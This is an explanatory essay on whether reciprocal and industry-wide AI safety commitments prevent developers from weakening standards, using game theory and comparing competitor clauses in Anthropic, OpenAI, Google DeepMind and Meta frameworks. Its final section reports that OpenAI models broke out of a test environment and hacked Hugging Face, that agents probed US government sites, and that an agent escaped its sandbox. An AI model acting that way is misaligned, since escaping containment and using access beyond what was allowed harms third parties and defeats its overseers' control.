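# Reciprocal and industry-wide AI safety commitments: do they stop developers weakening their standards?

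## What it means for a safety commitment to depend on rivals

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish promises about how they will keep those systems safe. Some of these promises, called reciprocal commitments, hold only while competitors make and keep comparable ones. People disagree about whether reciprocal commitments discourage companies from weakening their standards or give them a reason to do so.

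In a hypothetical case, a developer has promised not to release its next model until its security could stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained system. The work is slow and expensive. A rival with a model about as capable has made no such promise and releases it. The developer can keep its word and lose customers, while the rival's product creates much the same danger. Or it can drop the safeguard, which leaves two poorly guarded models instead of one. If the developer had said at the outset that it would do the work only if the rival did, the rival might have had a reason to go along. But the rival might also have refused, and then the developer would never have been obliged to do the work.

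Real companies describe their position in similar terms. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international means of slowing AI development. The signatories said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) noted that by September the heads of several of those companies were also calling for a slowdown, conditional on mutual collaboration and, to some extent, on government regulation.

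These companies are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Many publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangers the developer tests for and what safeguards it will apply. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. By early 2026, eleven other companies had similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Backsliding means weakening a safety commitment the developer has already made. The question is whether tying the commitment to rivals makes backsliding more or less likely.

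### Four kinds of promise

The simplest safety commitment is unconditional, meaning that the developer will keep it whatever its models can do and whatever anyone else does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made one on behalf of Anthropic, which he runs. He committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check whether it follows its own safety practices. He wanted governments to require the same of other developers, but Anthropic's commitment did not depend on their doing so. The rest of his plan was aimed at pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. This required common limits on speed, to be coordinated among companies and then among governments.

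A promise can instead depend on what the developer's own model can do. The Carnegie Endowment published a primer on these "if-then commitments" in 2024. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay its work if they are not ready. In the primer's main example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. If it can't meet both conditions, it should not deploy the model or even keep it. These requirements apply whatever rivals do, so the first developer to reach the capability bears the full burden before its rivals do.

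Under a reciprocal commitment, a developer's duties depend on what its competitors do. A competitor clause is the passage in a safety framework that creates this dependence. It can add duties when rivals are careful or remove them when rivals are careless. Anthropic has used both kinds. Under its earlier policy, as Williams and Freund explain, it started from a high level of safeguards and could lower them if competitors were not adopting similar ones. Since February 2026 it has started from a lower level, and it will adopt stronger safeguards if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

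The starting point matters a great deal because developers don't know exactly what their rivals are doing. If they did, both versions could lead to high standards among careful rivals and low standards among careless ones. A developer with a removing clause keeps its safeguards until it has grounds to think a rival lacks them, whereas a developer with an adding clause owes nothing extra until it has grounds to think its rivals are careful. Doubt therefore favours the weaker standard under an adding clause. People may also notice when a company uses a removing clause, because it has to take something away, whereas a company with an adding clause can keep the weaker standard by carrying on as before.

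Finally, several developers can sign a joint pledge. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia did this at the White House on September 29, 2026. Their one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for controls and auditing, and President Trump described it as "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Signing together need not make one company's duties depend on another's. The signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*), which sounds more like six separate promises than a bargain.

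Actual policies mix these kinds. Anthropic's earlier framework consisted mostly of if-then commitments, with an escape clause about rivals in a footnote.

### When carelessness always pays

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, helps show what a reciprocal promise can change. Suppose two firms, A and B, each choose to be careful or careless. The numbers below represent how well each firm does by its own judgment, with A's result first. They are illustrative, and their ranking matters more than their exact values.

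| | B careful | B careless |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A careless | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two researchers, Flood and Dresher, tried a game of this structure on a couple of colleagues in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prison sentences. If B is careful, A gets 5 by being careless and 3 by being careful. If B is careless, A gets 1 by being careless and 0 by being careful. So A does better by being careless whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both are therefore careless and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. This result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its own choice alone.

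An unconditional commitment by A to be careful doesn't solve this problem, because B can still be careless and get 5, leaving A with 0. Suppose instead that A commits to matching whatever B does, and that B chooses first, where A can see. If B is careful, A will be careful too and B gets 3; if B is careless, A will be careless too and B gets 1. B now does best by being careful, although the payoffs in the table haven't changed. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) states the general result that a conditional commitment is enough to overcome the prisoner's dilemma, while an unconditional one is not. It adds that a conditional commitment is usually much harder for one party to construct, probably because it binds that party to a more complicated pattern of behaviour.

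The idea is old. Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a bargainer may need to "commit himself to a conditional choice", and in 1971 Howard analysed prisoner's dilemmas in which one player's choice depends on the other's fixed action, as A's does here. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces this history and also discusses a problem that arises when both players make conditional promises. If A promises to match B and B promises to match A, they keep their promises whether both are careful or both are careless.

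One solution is for each firm to make its commitment depend on the other's promise instead of its conduct. Economists and computer scientists have studied this with players that are computer programs able to read each other's code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes McAfee's program, which cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If A submits that program, B gets 3 by submitting the same one and at most 1 by submitting anything else, because A will then be careless. Mutual care is therefore an equilibrium even if the firms play only once. Companies can't read each other's intentions like code, but the example shows that for a reciprocal promise to work this way, each side has to be able to tell exactly what the other has bound itself to do.

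### When care pays if the rival is careful too

In a different situation nobody wants to cheat a careful rival, and the trouble is doubt about whether the rival will be careful.

| | B careful | B careless |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A careless | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Here, a careless firm does slightly better when its rival is careful than when its rival is also careless (3 against 2). In *The Stag Hunt*, Brian Skyrms still counts games with a small effect like this as stag hunts, because the tension between risk and mutual benefit remains.

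A now prefers to be careful if B is careful (4 against 3) and careless if B is careless (2 against 0). There are two equilibria, one where both firms are careful and one where both are careless, and A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If *p* is the probability that B will be careful, A gets an average of 4*p* from being careful and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from being careless. Being careful is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, which means *p* is at least 2/3. A firm that thinks its rival is only slightly more likely than not to be careful will therefore still choose to be careless, even though it would much prefer that both were careful.

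In the stag hunt, an unconditional promise from A to be careful works if B believes it, because B then gets 4 from care and 3 from carelessness. A reciprocal promise also protects the firm that makes it. If A promises to be careful provided B is, A avoids the 0 it would get by being careful alone, and B still knows that its own care will bring it 4. Both firms can then be careful without taking a gamble. B has no temptation to be careless when A is careful, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it does, and the promise has to remove it.

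Even so, talk alone may not be enough. A careless firm earns 3 against a careful rival and 2 against a careless one, so a firm that intends to be careless would still want to convince its rival that it will be careful.

The game AI developers are in probably depends on how dangerous they think the technology is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, much as in the stag hunt. Faster safety research and more patient firms also favour pacing. The model counts only the firms' own lost profits, and a firm that also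 cared about everyone else's losses would hold back more readily.

Firms might also prefer that they both be careless. In any single round of the race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player gets 2 if both are unsafe and only 1 if both are safe. If only those payoffs mattered, a promise to match a rival's safety would be useless, because the rival would prefer the threatened outcome. But risk builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so mutual safety is better for both once the chance of disaster passes about 13 percent. Two developers in the same market who disagree about the danger could therefore also disagree about whether mutual safety is better for them.

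### Why it matters who can rewrite the promise

The matching promise in the prisoner's dilemma worked because A had bound itself. Suppose A can change its mind after B has chosen. If B was careless, A gets 1 for being careless and 0 for being careful, so B can believe A's threat to drop its safeguards. If B was careful, A gets 5 for being careless and 3 for keeping its word, so B cannot rely on A's promise to keep its safeguards. In the stag hunt, A wants to match B's choice in either case, so being revocable weakens the promise much less.

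Developers can revoke their safety frameworks. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a living document. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but no competitor or regulator has to agree. The company issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Many of the changes were small and some strengthened oversight, and there are decent reasons to revise a policy about a fast-changing technology. But a rival deciding whether to rely on the policy has to allow for the fact that Anthropic may change it again. *Conditional Recall* (2025) argues that a commitment has value only if other parties believe its maker will honour it, and lists code that someone can modify after inspection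 as one obstacle.

A revocable promise can still have value. With the numbers above, A gains 2 points by breaking its promise to a careful rival, so any larger penalty, whether in lost staff, customers or reputation, would give A reason to keep it. B also doesn't need to be certain that A will keep its promise. If B thinks A will do so with probability *q*, B averages 3*q* by being careful and gets 1 by being careless, so care is B's better choice once *q* is above 1/3. Some penalty does seem to exist, since Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after the February 2026 rewrite. Firms that deal with each other repeatedly can also punish a broken promise later. It is hard to say whether these penalties are large enough to make promises credible, and much of the disagreement about reciprocal commitments is over this question.

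In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei defends what he calls the "Race to the Top", the view that a developer should raise its standards without waiting for its rivals, because competition for staff and customers will lead them to raise theirs. Others think a developer should commit only while its rivals comply, which gives the rivals a reason to be careful and keeps the developer from falling behind for no benefit. Critics of this view object that conditional promises lower every firm's standards to those of the least careful developer. Still others think no voluntary agreement will last, however it is worded, unless rewards, penalties or law give developers a reason to keep it.

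## What developers' frameworks say about competitors

Each developer's framework has only a few sentences about competitors, but they can determine whether its stricter promises apply. Anthropic has written the most about competitors and has made the most changes to what it wrote.

### Anthropic's policies before 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic presented its Responsible Scaling Policy as a promise about its own models. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean the company would stop work if its safeguards weren't ready, whatever its rivals did.

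That was not quite right, because a footnote contained an escape clause, whose changes Williams and Freund trace. In the original 2023 policy, Anthropic could loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Under version 2, from October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer, even one that was not a bad actor, had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

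Emergencies of the kind Anthropic described in 2023 are rare, but competitors with similar models and weaker safeguards are fairly common. The 2024 wording therefore made the whole policy much more dependent on rivals than its summary suggested.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced its old policy rather than keeping it and relying on the escape clause when needed. Since version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A table lists the two in separate columns, which differ more as models become more capable.

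Anthropic's own commitments and its recommendations to the industry are nearly the same for models that could help people with a basic scientific education make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promises to keep its current protections, a package of filters, access controls and security measures called ASL-3, and expects these to meet the standard it recommends to everyone. For models that could help create new and worse weapons, it still promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more uses, along with advice to policymakers. It recommends that the industry do far more, making it unlikely that even a well-resourced group could steal the model or reliably get round its safeguards. This would probably require Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, a level Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by state-level adversaries.

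The loss of the promise to pause drew more attention than any other change. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It said that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and that the US government had shown little interest in safety rules. It also said that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards in the old policy. RAND described its own highest security level as "currently not possible".

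Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But it conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" and that it was preparing for one it thought likely. To use its old escape clause, Anthropic would have had to point to a rival that had crossed a threshold or was about to, but by rewriting the policy, it lowered its future obligations because of a forecast.

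One of those obligations may have been close to taking effect. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had become increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could automate the work of an entry-level researcher. For a model that could, the old policy required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The new policy has no such threshold. This doesn't prove that Anthropic rewrote the policy to escape the requirement. It had already promised reports on sabotage risk for its most capable new models, it published one on February 10, and it kept all its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund, who disliked the rewrite at first, came to think that admitting the constraints was better than leaving promises in the policy that the company would not keep.

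### Three scenarios in which rivals create duties

The competitor clauses in Anthropic's policy are now in Appendix A. They cover three scenarios, two of which concern only "highly capable" models. The latest version of the policy was 3.4, from July 2026, when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2.

Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it concludes that the model crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and is likely to accelerate further. Doubling is demanding because yearly gains multiply. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubled progress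 would mean a gain of roughly 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year.

**Anthropic in the lead.** If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument. This duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rival can therefore release Anthropic from the duty by catching up, whether or not the rival is careful, and doubt about the lead has a similar effect.

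**Competitors have strong safety measures.** This commitment applies when rivals have highly capable models or soon will, and Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* of them can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, as far as it can judge it, and delay its own work until it can. The commitment doesn't apply if even one competitor can't make the argument, or is careful but won't show its evidence. For example, if each rival independently had an 80 percent chance of satisfying Anthropic, the commitment would apply 64 percent of the time with two rivals and 41 percent with four. Anthropic doesn't specify which companies count as competitors.

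The real chances are probably lower. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential safety, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. Companies with those grades seem unlikely to pass Anthropic's test, although the graders were not applying it.

Neither of these two scenarios requires Anthropic to delay if a capable rival is close behind and can't show that it is careful. Competitive pressure is also strongest in that situation. Because the condition depends on what rivals can demonstrate rather than what they have promised, two developers with the same clause could each wait for the other to go first.

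Under its **general upleveling** clause, if Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it. The clause can apply even if only one competitor has the safeguard and the models are not highly capable. An expensive safeguard can qualify if it was also expensive for the competitor. The duty is weak because Anthropic need not delay anything while it tries, but Williams and Freund still think the clause is valuable and want other companies to copy it.

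Anthropic can always be more careful than these scenarios require. In April 2026 it added to the policy that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and it now says that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. On November 30 it delayed its newest model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a six-week delay to the release, which Amodei said he could extend if he was not satisfied with progress by January, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay to training. It is unclear whether any of the three scenarios required the delay. The decision suggests that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but competitors can't rely on a pause that the policy only permits as they could on one it requires.

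### Who decides when the duties begin

Anthropic judges whether it has reached the threshold, and it has redefined the threshold twice since the rewrite. In April it specified that progress in AI capabilities had to double, and that doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic says that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". Both changes look like honest attempts to make the definition more precise, but they also changed when two of the three scenarios could apply.

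People with detailed knowledge have since disagreed about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just under the required 2, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, read METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

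Anthropic partly settled the matter on November 10, when, as Zinner reports, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible, but Appendix A depends on whether Anthropic has a highly capable *model* or is about to develop one, and Anthropic did not identify any in the filing. It said that it was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy doesn't require it to announce when it thinks one of the scenarios applies.

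### When rivals' models justify going ahead

Competitors can also affect Anthropic's decisions outside Appendix A. Anthropic may release a model partly on the argument that its marginal risk is small because competitors' models already pose the same danger. This can work like a removing clause, since careless competitors make a release easier to justify.

Anthropic has attached extra disclosure to such decisions. It publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it relies partly on a marginal risk argument, the report must cover four further subjects:

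- what Anthropic knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards;
- how the comparison affected its assessment;
- any benefits of keeping its models available or developing better ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When a marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

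A company would be reluctant to publish a statement that its industry is dangerous and that it is going ahead anyway. But Anthropic itself judges whether the risk is high and how much the argument contributed to its decision. It may redact parts of the public report but must disclose that it has done so. An outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers highly capable models and the redactions leave readers unable to assess its conclusions. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would provoke as strong a reaction as breaking a promise to pause would have. They also point out that a company relying on the old escape clause would have had a reason to play down the risk its own model added. Anthropic still has that incentive, but it now has to put the argument in writing, where others can criticise it.

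### OpenAI's two promises

OpenAI has a clause that lets it reduce its requirements in response to competitors, with tighter conditions than Anthropic's old one. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a "high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risks had actually changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, as the framework specifies.

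OpenAI can't relax its standards merely because it expects a rival to be careless; the rival must already have released its system. Anthropic's 2024 clause allowed it to act on such an expectation. OpenAI's standard must also stay above the rival's. If safeguards ran from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and the rival at 3, OpenAI could drop to any level above 3, provided it could argue that the overall risk would hardly change. That gives OpenAI a lot of discretion, and critics think that clauses like this lower standards.

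OpenAI calls the framework a living document, so the wording may have changed since April 2025. It is not clear that OpenAI has ever used the clause. If it followed its own conditions, it should have publicly acknowledged any use.

OpenAI's older promise applies when a careful rival is ahead, whereas Anthropic's lead scenario restrains Anthropic only when it is ahead itself. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, might become a race with no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building it first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, and a company can easily persuade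 itself that its closest competitor is not careful enough to qualify.

### Other developers and the EU code

Google DeepMind used much looser wording in the framework it published in February 2025. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, since they would protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopted them. It added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind could use this wording to justify almost any departure from the framework, because the company set no standard of evidence and did not promise to announce a change.

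Meta's framework from the same month took competitors into account less directly. It defined a model's risk as critical if the model would *uniquely* enable someone to carry out one of several catastrophic scenarios, and Meta would stop developing such a model if it couldn't reduce the risk. If a competitor's model already offered the same help, Meta's would arguably no longer meet that definition. Meta could then continue development without lowering a safeguard or invoking an exception.

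The EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which details how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, also allows a comparison between models. A developer can do less assessment if its model is similarly safe to a reference model, or safer. But the developer must have good grounds to regard the reference model's risks as acceptable and must know that model in detail, so in practice it will usually be one of the developer's own. A developer couldn't use a careless rival's model to justify doing less assessment. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in separate documents, so the competitor clauses in its own policy don't release it from them.

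The main clauses compare as follows.

| Clause | Effect on duties | Trigger | Who judges | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's escape clause (2024) | Lowers | A rival passes a capability threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | No set notice; Anthropic would press the US government to act |
| Anthropic in the lead (2026) | Raises | Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Anthropic | Regular risk reports, but no notice that the scenario applies |
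| Competitors have strong safety measures (2026) | Raises | Strong evidence that every close rival can show it has contained catastrophic risk | Anthropic | Regular risk reports, but no notice that the scenario applies |
| General upleveling (2026) | Raises, but need not delay work | Strong evidence that one rival has a better safeguard at comparable cost | Anthropic | Regular risk reports, but no notice that the scenario applies |
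| Anthropic's marginal risk rule (2026) | Can justify going ahead despite high risk | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic relies partly on rivals' models to justify its decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and trust if the argument plays a major role | Comparison with rivals, its effect on the assessment, benefits, and advocacy |
| OpenAI's adjustment clause (2025) | Lowers | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Acknowledgement of the adjustment |
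| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Raises: stop competing and assist | A safety-conscious project is close to building artificial general intelligence first | OpenAI | No set notice |
| Google DeepMind's clause (2025) | Lowers | Other relevant organisations do not adopt similar protocols | Google DeepMind | No set notice |

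## The case for leading alone, and whether rivals followed

Amodei thinks a developer should raise its standards without waiting for its rivals. In September he said Anthropic aims to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and so to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". The idea of this race to the top is for one company to prove that it can act responsibly, and for what he calls "market-like forces" to bring the others along. In November he added that it doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind.

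If he is right, one careful company can raise standards across the industry without any agreement, and competitor clauses are mostly unnecessary. Otherwise, it pays for safeguards that its rivals skip.

### How one company could raise another's standards

Published research requires the least of a rival. When Anthropic publishes a way to shape a model's behaviour or prevent its misuse, other companies can use it. A rival only has to find the technique useful, even if it doesn't care about its reputation. This probably works well for safety methods that also improve the product, but it does much less for a safeguard whose main effect is to delay a release.

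Amodei describes recruitment in the most detail. He writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. "Almost without fail", he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have told them. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is implicit and decentralised. His account is plausible, since frontier developers compete for the same researchers, but outsiders can't check it because he calls the practice "X" and names none of the companies.

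He also expects published risk analyses to improve society's oversight of AI. One company's practice can then become a legal requirement for all developers, since legislators find it easier to require what a company has already shown to be workable. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Amodei now proposes federal legislation on risk assessment, testing, outside evaluators and the speed of development, and presents Anthropic's recent voluntary measures as first steps towards complying with that proposal.

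The prisoner's dilemma from the first section shows how strong these market forces would have to be. In that game, a firm that was careful alone got 0 while its careless rival got 5. Amodei is in effect disputing those payoffs. Suppose that when only one firm is careful, staff and customers worth *s* points move to that firm.

| | B careful | B careless |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | *s*, 5 − *s* |
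| A careless | 5 − *s*, *s* | 1, 1 |

If *s* is below 1, both firms are still careless. If *s* is above 2, care is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so the race to the top works as intended. Between 1 and 2, one firm is careful and the other isn't. At 1.5, for instance, neither firm gains by switching, because a careful A gets 1.5 and would get only 1 by dropping its safeguards, while a careless B gets 3.5 and would get only 3 by adopting them.

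Anthropic's commercial success shows that care is compatible with profit, which many people doubted. But the market may only have room for one company with a reputation for care, so its rivals may have no reason to follow.

Amodei says the strategy works best for the leading company, which can do more to raise others' standards, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A company that is behind can still have some of this influence, he adds, but less of it. He says Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years, has made many mistakes, and has at times given up revenue or much of its lead in the attempt.

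### What happened after the first safety framework

Safety frameworks offer the longest record for testing whether rivals follow a developer that acts first. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025.

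Other companies may have been following Anthropic's lead, but METR introduced the idea in 2023, before any company had adopted it, so they and Anthropic may all have been listening to the same outsiders. After May 2024, companies were also acting under a pledge they had made in front of governments in Seoul. OpenAI's framework is the most likely case of copying Anthropic because it predates that pledge. Naver, a South Korean internet company, and G42, an Emirati technology group, are weaker candidates. They probably don't lose many recruits to Anthropic, and government pressure seems a likelier reason for them to act.

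At least eight of the twenty companies that made the Seoul promise had no framework on METR's list a year and a half later. The twelve frameworks on the list differed in content. All twelve covered safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, and all reserved a way for the company to change its policy. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but only eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven described tests meant to draw out a model's full abilities. Eleven covered chemical or biological weapons, while six covered AI that automates AI research. Some of the safeguards in all twelve are expensive, so the cheap parts were not the only ones to spread.

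By the following February, Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause. If rivals imitate the leader when it raises its standards, they should also imitate it when it weakens them. Some evidence on whether they do emerged over the next few months.

### Practices that governments took up

Anthropic's commitment to host outside evaluators is a newer case. About two weeks after making it, Anthropic and five other companies signed the White House accord, which Amodei says "advocated similar steps across the industry". Anthropic has since started working with outside evaluators.

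These dates make it nearly impossible to separate the effect of Anthropic's example from the government's influence. Amodei would probably not mind, since he wanted governments to make other companies host evaluators too. But his wanting this suggests he didn't expect recruits and customers to persuade every rival in time. It is also much easier for a company to sign an accord that favours this practice than to host evaluators.

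The influence of law is clearer in some company documents. OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework, which tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement risks. It then wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, "to explain how we fulfill our regulatory obligations", which also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. This second document is better credited to regulation than to Anthropic's example, although Anthropic may deserve a share of the credit for having shown legislators what such a document could look like.

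Senate Bill 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches a list of subjects, including its capability thresholds, and to comply with what it wrote, but the developer still chooses the thresholds. A law like this can lead more developers to publish frameworks without getting them to adopt the leader's standards.

### The pauses of 2026

Stopping training is about the most expensive thing a developer can do for safety, and in 2026 OpenAI did it before Anthropic.

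In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Forlini (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, that OpenAI had halted some of its training in response, its first pause for safety reasons. The largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, were still on hold. New safeguards would increase the computing needed for parts of training by about 20 percent.

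OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's concern to the hack and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. According to Forlini, the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level.

Within six months of Anthropic giving up its promise to pause, OpenAI was acting on a similar promise, so rivals did not simply follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments. If Anthropic's 2023 example helped persuade OpenAI to write its framework, then the race to the top produced a rule that outlasted Anthropic's own version. That influence is very uncertain, but this is probably the best evidence in the record for Amodei's view. The hack alone might also have been enough to make OpenAI stop.

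The autumn is harder to read. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, described OpenAI's appeals for a slowdown on September 9. Two days later, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Amodei published his first pacing essay that weekend. Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably, as Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

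OpenAI was discussing coordination before Amodei's essay appeared, so the later support from two rivals does not by itself show that they followed his lead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that the industry needed tools for coordination "across labs and across countries". The vocabulary also came from elsewhere. Forlini traced OpenAI's use of "pacing" to a public letter that safety experts signed after the hack. The phrase "pacing the frontier" was already in general circulation when OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* listed it among its policy aims in October.

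OpenAI halted training again on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Lawmakers and technology experts were pressing the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. Three days later it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

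In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and Brockman wrote that the company's September pause in training and testing its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They connected the pause with an agent that had escaped from its sandbox, an isolated training environment, whereas reports at the time had emphasized the government websites. Both may have played a part.

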